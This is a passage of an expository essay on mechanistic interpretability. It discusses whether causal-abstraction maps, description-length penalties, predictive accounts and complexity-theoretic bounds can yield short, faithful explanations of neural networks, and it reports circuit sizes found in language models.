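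Simpler maps were more informative. The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, while the linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's ability. Sutter and colleagues say this makes it tempting to trust linear maps, but they have no formal argument for doing so. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may also have learned part of the task.

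### Explanations that carry over to new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and still defend causal abstraction. They think any invertible map is good enough for a minimal sense of "implements", because researchers can use it to work out exactly how to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. People usually also want to know what the network will do on inputs they haven't tested, or after further training.

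Suppose a child passes the pairs test with shapes and faces, and we explain this with the three-gate algorithm. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect the child to pass with shapes and arrows. The variable $B_2$ would then stand for "these two are the same" in general, not just for matching faces. A map that looks up each known input has no entry for arrows, so it gives no reason to expect the child to pass with them.

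Some evidence supports this reply. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map for IOI on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored poorly. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite work by Huang and colleagues, in which variables found with linear maps helped predict language models' behaviour on altered tasks. In one task, a model judged whether a price fell between two numbers, and the researchers changed the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

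However, the results depend on what kind of new input the researchers try. The maps for random Pythia models got their perfect scores on sentences they had not seen in training, but they did not work for new names, so a standard held-out test would have missed the problem. The reply also changes what makes a mapping explanatory, since it requires successful prediction on new inputs as well as an exact match under interventions.

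### Linear maps and parasite features

Another response is to allow only linear maps. This rules out the theorem's lookup tables, and it makes practical sense because later parts of the network can easily read information that lies along a straight direction in a layer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also limits how much its linear maps can stretch a vector, which should make it harder for a map to amplify faint signals.

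The drawback of a linear rule is that networks may store some variables in other ways. Sutter and colleagues cite studies that found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers in a helix. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues worry that a linear rule could exclude real structure, and prefer to choose the map by experiment.

Linear maps can also give false results. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number ("the key is", "the keys are"). They then add one neuron that records whether the subject is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before, and the subject's gender has no effect on the verb.

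Suppose the new neuron is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the direction that controls the verb is −0.5 for singular and +0.5 for plural. A rotation can define a new coordinate halfway between these two directions. The base sentence is about a man and the source sentence is about a woman, so their positions are (−1, −0.5) and (+1, −0.5). Copying the new coordinate from the source to the base moves the base by 1 in both original directions, to (0, +0.5). The verb direction now has its plural value, so the model writes "are" instead of "is".

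The intervention created the subject's gender's apparent control over the verb, as it did with the unused variable $D_1$. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They found such features in language models trained on two tasks, syntactic agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching the algorithm under interventions is necessary for a correct explanation but not sufficient, even with linear maps.

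Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study a different restriction in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* They start with a network's variables already divided into blocks, one for each concept, and identify which changes of coordinates preserve every constructive abstraction built on those blocks. These are the changes that transform the coordinates within each block in any invertible way, however complicated, and then move whole coordinates to new positions.

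Changes of variables that mix blocks can turn a simple intervention into something else. In their example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1, and a new variable, the XOR of the two, replaces $x_1$. Setting $x_1$ to 0 then means copying $x_2$ into the new variable. Redefining $B_2$ as $[D_1 = D_2]$ mixes variables in the same way. This mixing is a reason to distrust that map without requiring maps to be linear, but only if researchers have already found the right blocks.

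### Charging for the map

If complicated maps are the problem, researchers could count a map's complexity as part of the explanation. Sutter and colleagues note that an earlier debate about probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations, had the same structure. A powerful probe can itself learn to compute the variable. Some researchers therefore weighed probes' accuracy against their complexity, or judged them by description length, but the field never settled on a solution.

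There is a precedent for doing this with maps. In *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which concerns programs that learn by trial and error, the best abstraction map is the one that keeps both the errors and the length of the map's description low. For a neural network, the total would be

$$L(\text{algorithm}) + L(\text{map}) + L(\text{outcomes the algorithm gets wrong}).$$

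This has the form of a two-part code, so the view seems to turn into the description-length view. We can test this with the ABAB–ABBA algorithm on 100,000 sentences. Setting the variable to each of its two values in every sentence gives 200,000 outcomes, each one of two names. The hidden layer has 1,024 dimensions, as in the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues used, and each stored number takes 16 bits. The accuracies and the program length are only illustrative.

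| Map | Bits for the map | Bits for wrong outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| One direction, right 99% of the time | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| A stored table of what to do in each case, always right | At least 200,000 | 0 |
| A 1,000-character program that works out the algorithm's answer and searches for a hidden state that produces it, always right | 8,000 | 0 |

Penalising a map by the length of the shortest program that computes it rules out the stored table, which takes about as many bits as the outcomes it reproduces. But the program in the last row gets a smaller penalty than the single direction, even though that program carries out the algorithm itself. Sutter and colleagues' proof comes close to giving a method for writing such programs, so the penalty doesn't prevent trivial mappings. It would also have to cover the computation that the map performs, or researchers would have to restrict maps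 to a simple family before measuring their length.

Description length compares hypotheses about the same data, but here the map determines which interventions researchers carry out, so different maps produce different data. A map can get a short total description by defining interventions whose outcomes suit the algorithm. A parasite feature does this with a single direction, which takes the same number of bits to specify as a direction the network uses. Researchers therefore need other evidence to tell the two apart, such as whether the network's connections carry the variable to the output when nobody intervenes.

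## The view that an explanation is judged by what it lets people predict

The fifth view, which draws on the philosophy of science, holds that a mechanism explains a behaviour if someone who knows the mechanism can predict what the network will do in cases nobody has examined, or after changes nobody has made. The mechanism's size matters only because it affects what people can do with it. Defenders of causal abstraction also want a good mapping to hold on new inputs, but on this view prediction is the main standard rather than an extra requirement.

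### Questions about what would have happened

The philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock hold that an explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. As *Invariance and Explanatory Depth* summarizes their account, a rule $Y = f(X)$ helps explain why $Y$ has its value if it fits the actual values of $X$ and $Y$ and still holds after at least one possible intervention on $X$. A falling barometer, for example, predicts a storm, but moving the needle by hand doesn't cause one, so the reading doesn't explain the storm.

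Hitchcock and Woodward argued that one explanation is deeper than another if it keeps holding under a wider range of changes. In the IOI task, the rule "the model prefers the name that occurs once" holds when we change the names, so it explains something. The 26-head circuit is a deeper explanation because it also lets us predict the effects of changes inside the model, such as removing the name movers.

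This account gives no reason to reject a mechanism for being very large. We could use a copy of GPT-2 small to predict correctly what the model would do if we changed its inputs or removed any of its parts. *Explanatory abstractions* (2016) discusses the underlying difficulty. If explaining something means giving information about what depends on what, it is hard to see why we value explanations that leave information out.

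A statement with fewer details can cover more cases. For example, the statement "Any network that finds the repeated name and suppresses it will output the other name" applies to GPT-2 small, the same model after further training, and any other model that works this way. A copy of the weights covers only one model, and each run gives that model's output for only one input.

### Which details make a difference

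Strevens (2011) gives a more direct reason to leave out details in *Depth*, an essay about his book of the same name. He thinks a good explanation includes only the causes that make a difference to whether something happens, and omits those that affect only how it happens. In his view, a good explanation is the least detailed causal story that still makes the outcome certain or very probable.

His examples include Boyle's law, which states that a gas's pressure is inversely proportional to its volume. The standard explanation assumes that the molecules never collide. They do, but the law would hold either way, and leaving the collisions out shows that they don't matter. A circuit diagram that replaces the heads outside the circuit with averages makes a similar simplification, which is harmless only if those heads don't affect the behaviour.

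Whether a part makes a difference depends on what we want to explain. Removing backup name mover 9.0 from a weakened IOI circuit barely changed the logit gap, and the correct name still had the higher logit. The head therefore belongs in an explanation of the exact gap, but probably not in an explanation of why the model prefers "Mary".

For Strevens, a very large mechanism can have a short explanation even if none of its parts can be removed. The network that adds a hundred numbers is an example, because the details of how each node carries its number make no difference to the total. If each part contributed in its own way, the explanation would have to be long. We also can't shorten an explanation by joining unrelated mechanisms with "or". A review of his book *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists cohesion, generality and accuracy as the three qualities that Strevens balances.

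Strevens also discusses explanations that treat part of a system as a black box. Wang and colleagues did this when they left GPT-2's MLPs running without studying them. In *Explanation and Understanding* (2011), Potochnik argues against Strevens that an explanation can be better because of the background it takes for granted.

The new mechanists are philosophers who explain something by describing its parts, what they do and how they are organized. Critics have accused them of thinking that more detail is always better, which would make the copy of a network the best explanation. Carl Craver, a leading mechanist, rejects this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he accepts that an ideally complete explanation will often be very unwieldy and people have legitimate practical reasons to omit details.

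Mechanists add that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that relevance depends on the contrast we ask about. Asking why a model outputs "Mary" rather than "John" is different from asking why it outputs "Mary" rather than "the". The IOI circuit explains only the first contrast, because Wang and colleagues' ablations left in place the information that a name should come next. A broader question usually has more relevant details, so on this account a very large mechanism may be the right answer to a very broad question, and its size is an inconvenience rather than a flaw in the explanation.

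### The explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by the kind of explanation it produces. Such an explanation must be

- model-level: it is about the network, not the software around it;
- ontic: it refers to things that really exist in the network;
- causal-mechanistic: it gives a continuous chain of causes from input to output;
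- falsifiable: it makes predictions that a test could contradict.

The first condition limits what these explanations can predict. People mostly deal with systems that combine a network with other software, such as search tools or other models, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explaining the network alone may not be enough to understand such a system.

A copy of the network appears to meet all four conditions, so the definition doesn't limit size. Simplicity matters only when we choose between valid explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose making that choice by explanatory virtues, which are qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true. They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important.

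Fruitfulness is success on new data. If $x_T$ is the data that researchers used to develop an explanation $E$, and $x_I$ is data they didn't yet have, then

$$\text{accuracy} = P(x_T \mid E), \qquad \text{fruitfulness} = P(x_I \mid E).$$

The new data may resemble the old, or researchers may look for unusual cases in an effort to prove the explanation wrong.

An explanation's simplicity can be measured by the number of things it mentions, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. The first measure corresponds to counting a circuit's parts, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that it treats simple and complicated things alike. They think description length works better for sparse autoencoders, but consider it an open question which measure is right for the whole field.

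An explanation is hard to vary if small edits can't improve the balance between its accuracy and its complexity $k(E)$. Formally, it is at a local maximum of

$$\log P(x_T \mid E) - k(E).$$

If we measure both terms in bits, this is the negative of the total length of a two-part code. An explanation is therefore hard to vary when no small edit shortens the whole message, so this virtue includes much of the description-length view.

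Other virtues include being consistent, making precise predictions, explaining several observations together, and appealing to general laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi used the list to grade four methods. They treated circuits and causal abstraction as one method, because one can formally describe what a circuit does by mapping it to an algorithm.

| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering (grouping similar inputs or activations) | Falsifiable, and as simple as the number of groups allows | Gives no causes, and may predict unusual inputs badly |
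| Sparse autoencoders | Accuracy, falsifiability, and tests on new data | Researchers can add features without clear justification, and some features hardly affect the output |
| Circuits and causal abstraction | Falsifiability, and accuracy under interventions | Researchers mostly study one circuit at a time and have few general laws about circuits |
| Compact proofs | Accuracy, simplicity and precision | Nobody knows how to get useful bounds for much larger models |

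The grades reflect how well each method takes the virtues into account, not how good any particular explanation is. The framework also gives no weights for trading one virtue against another, so we can't use it to choose between a circuit of 13 edges and one of 400 that predicts slightly better.

### Predicting when a model is wrong

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a mechanism found on ordinary inputs helps predict a language model's behaviour on unusual ones. They tried to predict whether the eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 would answer a question correctly.

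Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a known algorithm and uses distributed alignment search to find where the model stores the algorithm's variables. For IOI, the key variable records whether the answer is the first or second name in the sentence. To test a new sentence, the method copies the variable's value from that sentence into the model's runs on several ordinary sentences that the model completes correctly. If the model then outputs the name in the matching position each time, the new sentence probably produced a clear and usable value, and the method predicts that the model will complete the new sentence correctly.

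They compared this with two methods that don't use a mechanism. One uses the probability the model assigned to its own answer as a measure of confidence. The other trains a probe on the activations at the last prompt token to tell right answers from wrong ones. The scores below give the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

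| Task and change | Model's accuracy, before and after | Confidence (best version) | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a price is in a range, new currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| IOI, names in another language | 98%, 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
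| Multiple-choice exam questions, distracting text added | 65%, 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, prompt reworded | 97%, 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Huang and colleagues tested ten such changes, and counterfactual simulation did best on eight. On average it scored 13.84% higher than the earlier methods. The advantage was largest for the first two tasks, whose algorithms researchers know well. On the last task it was smaller than the variation between runs.

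Counterfactual simulation differs from the other methods in several ways, so its success alone doesn't show that knowing the mechanism helped. A better comparison uses the same kind of probe throughout and changes only which activations it reads. Averaged over the ten changes, the probe scored 0.78 on activations that carry the algorithm's variables, 0.71 at the last token, and 0.68 on activations that don't carry them. Knowing which activations carry the variables evidently helped, but the whole advantage over the last token came from the first three tasks. On the other two, the scores were almost identical, probably because the last token carries the variables anyway.

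Huang and colleagues also found that variables with higher interchange intervention accuracy were usually better predictors of whether the model answered correctly, except when that accuracy was close to 100%. Some variables in early layers had strong effects under intervention but predicted poorly, likely because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is correct. If two candidate variables match an algorithm equally well, Huang and colleagues suggest preferring the one that predicts better. This gives researchers a way to choose between mappings, which they need if unrestricted maps can match almost any algorithm.

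These results are good evidence that the model relies on the same variables for ordinary and unusual inputs, but weaker evidence that knowing a mechanism lets people predict what a model will do. Counterfactual simulation predicts only whether an answer is right, not what the answer will be, and it requires running the model on the new input first and then several more times. A program makes the predictions, so the experiments don't show whether a person who had read about the mechanism could have made them.

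### A black box that forecasts well

Suppose someone trains a second large network on billions of the first network's inputs and outputs until it predicts the first network's answers almost perfectly. Anyone could use those predictions without learning anything about why the first network gives the answers it does. If prediction were all that mattered, the second network would be an excellent explanation.

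Most philosophers would disagree with this view. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) notes that the new mechanists reject models that only state which outputs follow from which inputs. Weslake discusses a related problem for an older theory, on which explaining an event means showing that we should have expected it. Two arguments can justify the same expectation equally well even though one explains the event better, so how well an argument explains must depend on something else. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare forecasts of this kind to an oracle's prophecies, which we can believe only for outside reasons such as the oracle's record.

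A defender of the predictive view can reply that a predictor with a good record may do worse when conditions change. In one small example, Huang and colleagues' probe scored 0.955 on ordinary price questions, better than counterfactual simulation's 0.907, but fell to 0.627 with the new currency format. This is a practical advantage for mechanisms, but doesn't settle the matter, because a larger predictor trained on more varied data might handle the new currency too.

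Woodward's account suggests another reply, that the black box can't predict the effects of changes inside the first network. But someone could train the black box on ablation results as well, and a copy of the first network can already predict those effects.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi can exclude the second network because they require explanatory faithfulness, meaning that the steps of an explanation match what the model computes at each layer. A black box that reaches the same answers by other steps fails this test. The copy matches the model at every layer, so they still need simplicity to rule it out.

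The predictive view does better if it counts only the predictions a person can work out from an explanation without running the network or a substitute for it. That excludes the black box and the copy. It also makes size important again, because people can follow only so many steps.

### An explanation too long to hold in mind

A correct explanation can be far too long for anyone to remember. The labels for Bushnaq and colleagues' small model would fill a book. If label length grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a model the size of Llama 3 would need nearly ten million words of labels.

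An aircraft mechanic can use a maintenance manual too long to memorize by finding the pages about one fault. By the same reasoning, the size that matters for an explanation is the amount someone needs to answer one question. For a single token in the smaller model, that would be a few pages of labels. But if every question required the whole explanation, answering one would amount to running the network by hand.

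How precise an explanation must be also depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a less precise explanation than someone who has to guarantee its performance. The best explanation also depends on which concepts the reader already has, so no single length marks the point where an explanation becomes too long.

A network might rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect its behaviour but which no human could understand. Even a short explanation in terms of these concepts would be useless to people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore propose a conjecture, explanatory optimism, that humans can understand everything important about how such a network behaves, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as memory aids. A weaker version covers only most of the important behaviour. They offer no argument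 for either version, and say that if the weaker one is false, researchers may need to reconsider the whole project of explaining networks to people.

Tools alone don't remove the problem. If an AI system reads a ten-million-word explanation and predicts what the network will do, the person who receives the prediction is again relying on an oracle. The explanation helps that person only if the system can point to a few parts that support the prediction and that the person can check.

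## Whether a whole model can have a short explanation

A ten-million-word explanation may be that long because researchers haven't found a shorter one, or because none exists. Similarly, if a circuit keeps growing towards the full network as the tests get stricter, researchers may be searching poorly, or the network may have no smaller part that performs the task. Some recent papers argue mathematically that a capable model can't have an explanation that is both short and complete.

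### The shortest program

These papers measure complexity by the length of computer programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the number of bits in the shortest program that prints it. It is low for a repeating pattern and almost certainly high for a long series of coin tosses, as in Grünwald's examples.

We can prove the claim about coin tosses by counting. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself.

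Finding a short program for a string shows that the string has low complexity, but no general method can show that a shorter program doesn't exist.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) applies the idea to whole models. The complexity $K(f)$ of a model $f$ is the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as $f$ on every input. Rao proves that an explanation without errors needs at least $K(f)$ bits, and that any significantly simpler explanation disagrees with the model on at least one input. Both results follow almost directly from the definition, since no program shorter than $K(f)$ bits can match the model on every input. They don't establish how large $K(f)$ is for any real model, and an error on one input among billions would rarely matter.

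Rao has a stronger result for random functions, whose output for each $n$-bit input is set by a separate coin toss. In the printed theorem, every explanation shorter than about $2^n - n$ bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This can't be right, because a table that stores the answers for 60% of the inputs and guesses the rest is wrong on only about 20%. The proof does work for explanations of up to about $0.18 \times 2^n$ bits. For nearly every random function on 20-bit inputs, this still means every explanation shorter than about 189,000 bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs.

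### A lower bound on the length of an explanation

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a theorem relating an explanation's length to how well the model predicts. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any precision. This is much stricter than faithfulness for a circuit, which concerns only one task.

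Let $X$ be a prompt and $Y$ the correct output, and let $Q(Y \mid X)$ be the probability that the model gives to that output. The log loss, $-\log_2 Q(Y \mid X)$, is low when the model predicts well. If $\ell(X)$ is the number of bits in a completely faithful explanation of the model's behaviour on $X$, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 Q(Y \mid X)] + \mathbb{E}[\ell(X)] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[\log_2(\ell(X)+1)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[C(Y \mid X)] + c.$$

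Here $C(Y \mid X)$, the conditional complexity of the output, is the length of the shortest program that prints $Y$ when given $X$. The constant $c$ doesn't depend on the model. If the outputs are complex and the model predicts them well, the explanation has to be long.

The proof treats the explanation as the first half of a two-part code. Bob has the prompt, and Alice sends him the explanation, which he uses to calculate the probability of every output. She then sends about $-\log_2 Q(Y \mid X)$ more bits to pick out the right one. The logarithmic term covers the bits that mark where the explanation ends. Together the two parts form a program that prints the output, so they can't be much shorter than the shortest such program.

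A long explanation might still be easy to understand if it were very repetitive. Suzuki and Wang reply that a short program could then generate it, and the bound would apply to that program too. They add that the argument covers a model's internal values if we count them as part of its output.

### How much of the complexity is randomness

Suppose a prompt asks for a thousand coin tosses. Nearly every correct output has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, so the right-hand side of the inequality is large. But a perfect model gives each sequence a probability of $2^{-1000}$, so its log loss is also 1,000 bits. The inequality therefore allows a very short explanation, such as "all sequences are equally likely".

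No model's average log loss can be lower than the entropy of the outputs, which measures how unpredictable they are even to someone who knows the correct probabilities. Only complexity beyond the entropy can force an explanation to be long. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their inequality no longer implies anything about explanations if we replace the complexity in it with the entropy.

They also prove that the complexity can exceed the entropy by any amount. Their example has one prompt with one correct output, a fixed string that no short program can print. The entropy is zero because the answer never varies. A model that always gives this answer has a log loss of zero, so its explanation must be about as long as the string's shortest program. A chatbot that could recite a particular published table of random digits would be a similar case.

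The example proves that the bound can be strong, but not that it is strong for the tasks people give to language models. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that those tasks are complex. Their evidence is that nobody could write a program that generated good text before large language models, which suggests that no short program does it well.

The theorem is also limited because it bounds the explanation for each prompt separately. An output is never much more complex than its own length, because a program can simply contain the text and print it. So for an answer of 3,000 characters, the theorem can't require an explanation much longer than 3,000 characters. An explanation of the whole model must be at least about as long as the one for any single prompt, but this still only requires it to be about as long as one answer. The model's weights are vastly longer. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a model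 with seven billion parameters takes up 28 billion bits even at four bits per parameter, which would take someone about seven years to read day and night.

The same reasoning gives a much stronger bound when applied to many prompts at once. For example, a model might correctly give the birth dates of a million people born over a century. Each date takes about 15 bits to specify, and knowing some of them hardly helps predict the others. An explanation from which Bob could calculate all the model's answers would therefore need about 15 million bits, or nearly two million characters.

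This explanation is long because the model stores many unrelated facts, even if it retrieves them all in the same simple way. "It finds the person and retrieves the stored date" could be a good account of the mechanism, but it isn't completely faithful in Suzuki and Wang's sense, because nobody can work out a birth date from it.

### Most programs have no short algorithm

Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, reaches a similar conclusion without considering prediction. He defines an algorithm as a graph whose edges are labelled with operations, such as "divide and keep the remainder". A program implements the algorithm if we can build the program by replacing each operation in the graph with a piece of code.

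On this definition, the complete list of a neural network's matrices could count as an algorithm. Seiller thinks such a list is too detailed to be informative, so he asks which programs have a succinct algorithm. An algorithm is succinct if its size becomes a negligible fraction of the program's size as programs get larger. Seiller concludes that the share of programs with a succinct algorithm tends to zero.

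There are $2^{1000}$ strings of 1,000 bits, but fewer than $2^{101}$ descriptions of 100 bits or less. If each description determines one program, at most one in $2^{899}$ of those strings can be a program with such a short description.

The argument depends on a fixed procedure for turning algorithms into programs. Without one, an algorithm with a single edge labelled "do the operation" would fit every program, because the operation could be the entire program. Unrestricted alignment maps cause the same problem for causal abstraction, because the map itself can perform the computation attributed to the algorithm.

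Seiller infers that we shouldn't expect "generic parameter configurations" of a neural network, meaning those with random weights, to have succinct algorithms. The networks people use are trained, and he leaves open whether those are different.

### Whether training makes networks simpler

Some trained networks are not typical programs. The models that add two numbers modulo 59 have a short algorithm, which Yip and colleagues described. Their weights also have a short description, the training recipe, because a short program can generate the addition table they learned from. For a large language model, the recipe is not a shorter description if the training data take up more space than the weights.

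In *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026) estimated how the complexity of a network's weights changes during training. They rounded the weights, grouped their bits by significance, and cut each group into four-by-four blocks. They looked up each block in a table that other researchers had compiled by running huge numbers of very small programs. A block counts as simple if many of those programs print it.

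The estimated complexity fell as networks learned and rose when they overfitted, fitting their training data at the expense of new data. It also tracked grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new data long after it has memorized the training data. The weights of 100 trained models had lower complexity in their most significant bits than random weights did.

This is good evidence that training adds structure, but the method detects only small local patterns. The random weights in such a comparison normally come from a short program and a seed, so their true complexity is low, but the method overestimates it. The method could also miss structure in trained weights. Different weights can compute the same function, so the function may be simple even when the weights are complex.

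Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, offers a theoretical reason to expect simple functions. Researchers usually train networks with weight decay, which keeps pushing the weights towards zero. Musat studied transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and whose weights are multiples of a fixed step $\delta$. For these, the smallest weights $\theta$ that compute a function $f$ satisfy

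$$\min_\theta \frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

as $K(f)$ grows. The numerator on the left adds up the sizes of the weights, each raised to the power $p$. Every non-zero weight adds at least 1 to the left-hand side, so a network with a small total has few of them. Someone can describe such a network briefly by listing where the non-zero weights are, which takes a logarithmic number of bits for each. Musat also shows how to store any program in the positions of a network's non-zero weights with almost no waste. By this formula, a function whose shortest program has a million bits needs roughly 50,000 non-zero weights.

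Weight decay therefore favours functions with short programs, but the theorem applies only to the best possible solution of the training problem. Training isn't guaranteed to find that solution, and most language models don't loop in this way.

Even a network far simpler than a random one may have no short explanation. If 99% of the 28 billion bits in Suzuki and Wang's example were redundant, the remaining 280 million would still fill about six million words. So it's plausible that a complete explanation of a large language model has to be very long, and that a mechanism covering everything the model does has to approach the model's size. But since no general method can rule out a shorter program, researchers who end up with a huge mechanism can't use these theorems to show that they searched well.

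### One behaviour on a stated range of inputs

Researchers usually want to explain one behaviour, which can be simple even if the whole model is not. Suppose a table gives an eight-bit output for every whole number from 0 to 9,999. The first seven bits of each output come from coin tosses. The last bit is 1 if the input is even and 0 if it is odd, but it is flipped for 100 random inputs below 1,000.

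The whole table has almost no regularity to exploit, but the rule for the last bit fits in a sentence of 40 characters. With 8 bits per character, these are the approximate lengths of several explanations:

| What it explains | Inputs covered | Errors | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight bits | All | None | 70,800 |
| The last bit | All | None | 780 |
| The last bit | All | 1% | 320 |
| The last bit | 1,000 and above | None | 320 |

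By the counting argument, almost certainly no program much shorter than 70,000 bits can reproduce the whole table. A circuit that reproduces the table must store that much information, which takes about 4,400 weights at 16 bits each, or fewer if the pattern of connections also carries information. A better search therefore almost certainly couldn't find a much smaller circuit.

A circuit for the last bit could be tiny, since it only has to check whether a number is even. If researchers found a large one, the randomness of the other seven bits wouldn't explain its size. Their search might have missed a smaller circuit, or the network might have memorized the last bit separately for each input. If the network had memorized it, the behaviour would still have a short description, but an accurate account of the mechanism would be long. The theorems of Rao and of Suzuki and Wang concern what a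 model outputs, so they don't settle which of these happened.

Rao objects to regulations that demand "full explainability" without specifying how much error is acceptable. He proposes that requirements state the relevant inputs, the largest acceptable error, the kind of explanation allowed and its maximum complexity, all chosen for a particular purpose. Suzuki and Wang likewise recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for an application, but they leave the limits on incomplete explanations to future work.

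An explanation that allows even a tiny error can be far shorter than a completely faithful one. Suzuki and Wang start with a simple rule for the probabilities of outputs, then move a tiny amount of probability to one output that has no short program. Anyone with an exact description of the new probabilities could find that output by checking which one had become more likely. The exact description must therefore be about as long as the shortest program for that output, which can be as long as we like. The original rule is still simple and predicts almost as well.

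The size of an explanation can depend just as much on the range of inputs it covers. One way to approximate a smooth function is to divide its inputs into a grid and store one value for each cell. With ten divisions per input, a function of ten inputs needs ten billion values and a function of 1,000 inputs needs $10^{1000}$. But Rao points out that real data with 1,000 measurements per example may lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, and an explanation that covers only that surface needs far fewer values.

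Narrowing the range of inputs can also make an explanation short for a trivial reason. Rao argues that for smooth functions, the length of an explanation grows only logarithmically with the size of the region it covers. The proof works for regions so small that the output barely changes and a single number is accurate enough. For larger regions, it assumes that a short program can return the right value for each part without storing those values, which isn't true in general. For a single input, the model's own answer is a short and perfectly accurate description of its behaviour, but it doesn't help with any other input.

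## How small faithful circuits are in practice

Researchers have to measure the size of the circuit for a particular behaviour in a particular model, because no theorem gives it. Most look for circuits in a model without changing its weights. Others train a model to have small circuits, or retrain an existing one. Their circuits are much smaller, but retraining changes the model, so a circuit found in a retrained model may not explain the original.

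### Circuits in frozen models

Large models have too many edges to test one at a time, so researchers usually estimate how important each edge is. A popular method is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It compares the signal an edge carries on an input with the signal it carries on a corrupted version of that input, then uses the model's gradients to estimate how much replacing the first with the second would change the output. Researchers keep the highest-scoring edges as the circuit and give all the others their corrupted signals.

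*GKnow* used EAP-IG to find circuits for gendered words in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. In one task, the model should continue "The woman is nice, isn't" with "she". The researchers tried the top 10,000 edges, then the top 20,000, and so on, looking for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance. Because they started at 10,000 edges, they could not have found a smaller circuit even if one existed.

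*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that chooses all the edges together. Each edge gets a number between 0 and 1, which sets how much of its signal comes from the real input rather than a corrupted one. Gradient descent pushes most of the numbers to 0 while keeping the circuit's output close to the model's. The results show that a better search can find a much more faithful circuit of the same size. On IOI in GPT-2 small, with 96.6% of the edges removed, the divergence from the model's output was 0.25, compared with 3.47 for a simpler version of attribution patching.

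Bhaskar and colleagues then applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code. The task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "(not False) and True". They found one circuit for prompts with instructions and another for prompts with three worked examples.

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single exam question. They found that the usual faithfulness formula gave unstable results on such questions, so they used

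$$1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{m(N)-m(C)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}\right|,\ 1\right),$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is now the model's score on a corrupted question. This penalizes a circuit equally for doing better or worse than the model. On one question, the model's margin for the right answer was −0.04, its margin on the corrupted question was −0.16, and the circuit's margin was 0.10. The usual formula scores this circuit above 200%, and the new one scores it 0.

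With ordinary EAP-IG, Wu and Barez needed about half of the model's edges to reach an average score of 0.6. They then had another model reword each question in nine ways, ran EAP-IG on all ten versions, and kept whichever of the ten circuits was most faithful on the original question. This reduced the number of edges by a factor of 40:

| Source | Model and edges in its graph | Task | Faithfulness | Edges in the circuit |
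|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GKnow* | Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B, over a million each | Gendered words | At least 80% of performance | 10,000 (under 1%) to 100,000 (under 7%) |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | CodeLlama-13B, 3,872,820 | Logical expressions, with instructions | Same answer as the model on 90% of expressions | 1,041 (0.03%) |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | CodeLlama-13B, 3,872,820 | Logical expressions, with worked examples | Same answer on 91% | 1,464 (0.04%) |
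| Wu and Barez, ordinary search | Llama-3.2-1B, 386,713 | One exam question at a time | Average score of 0.6 | 200,000 (52%) |
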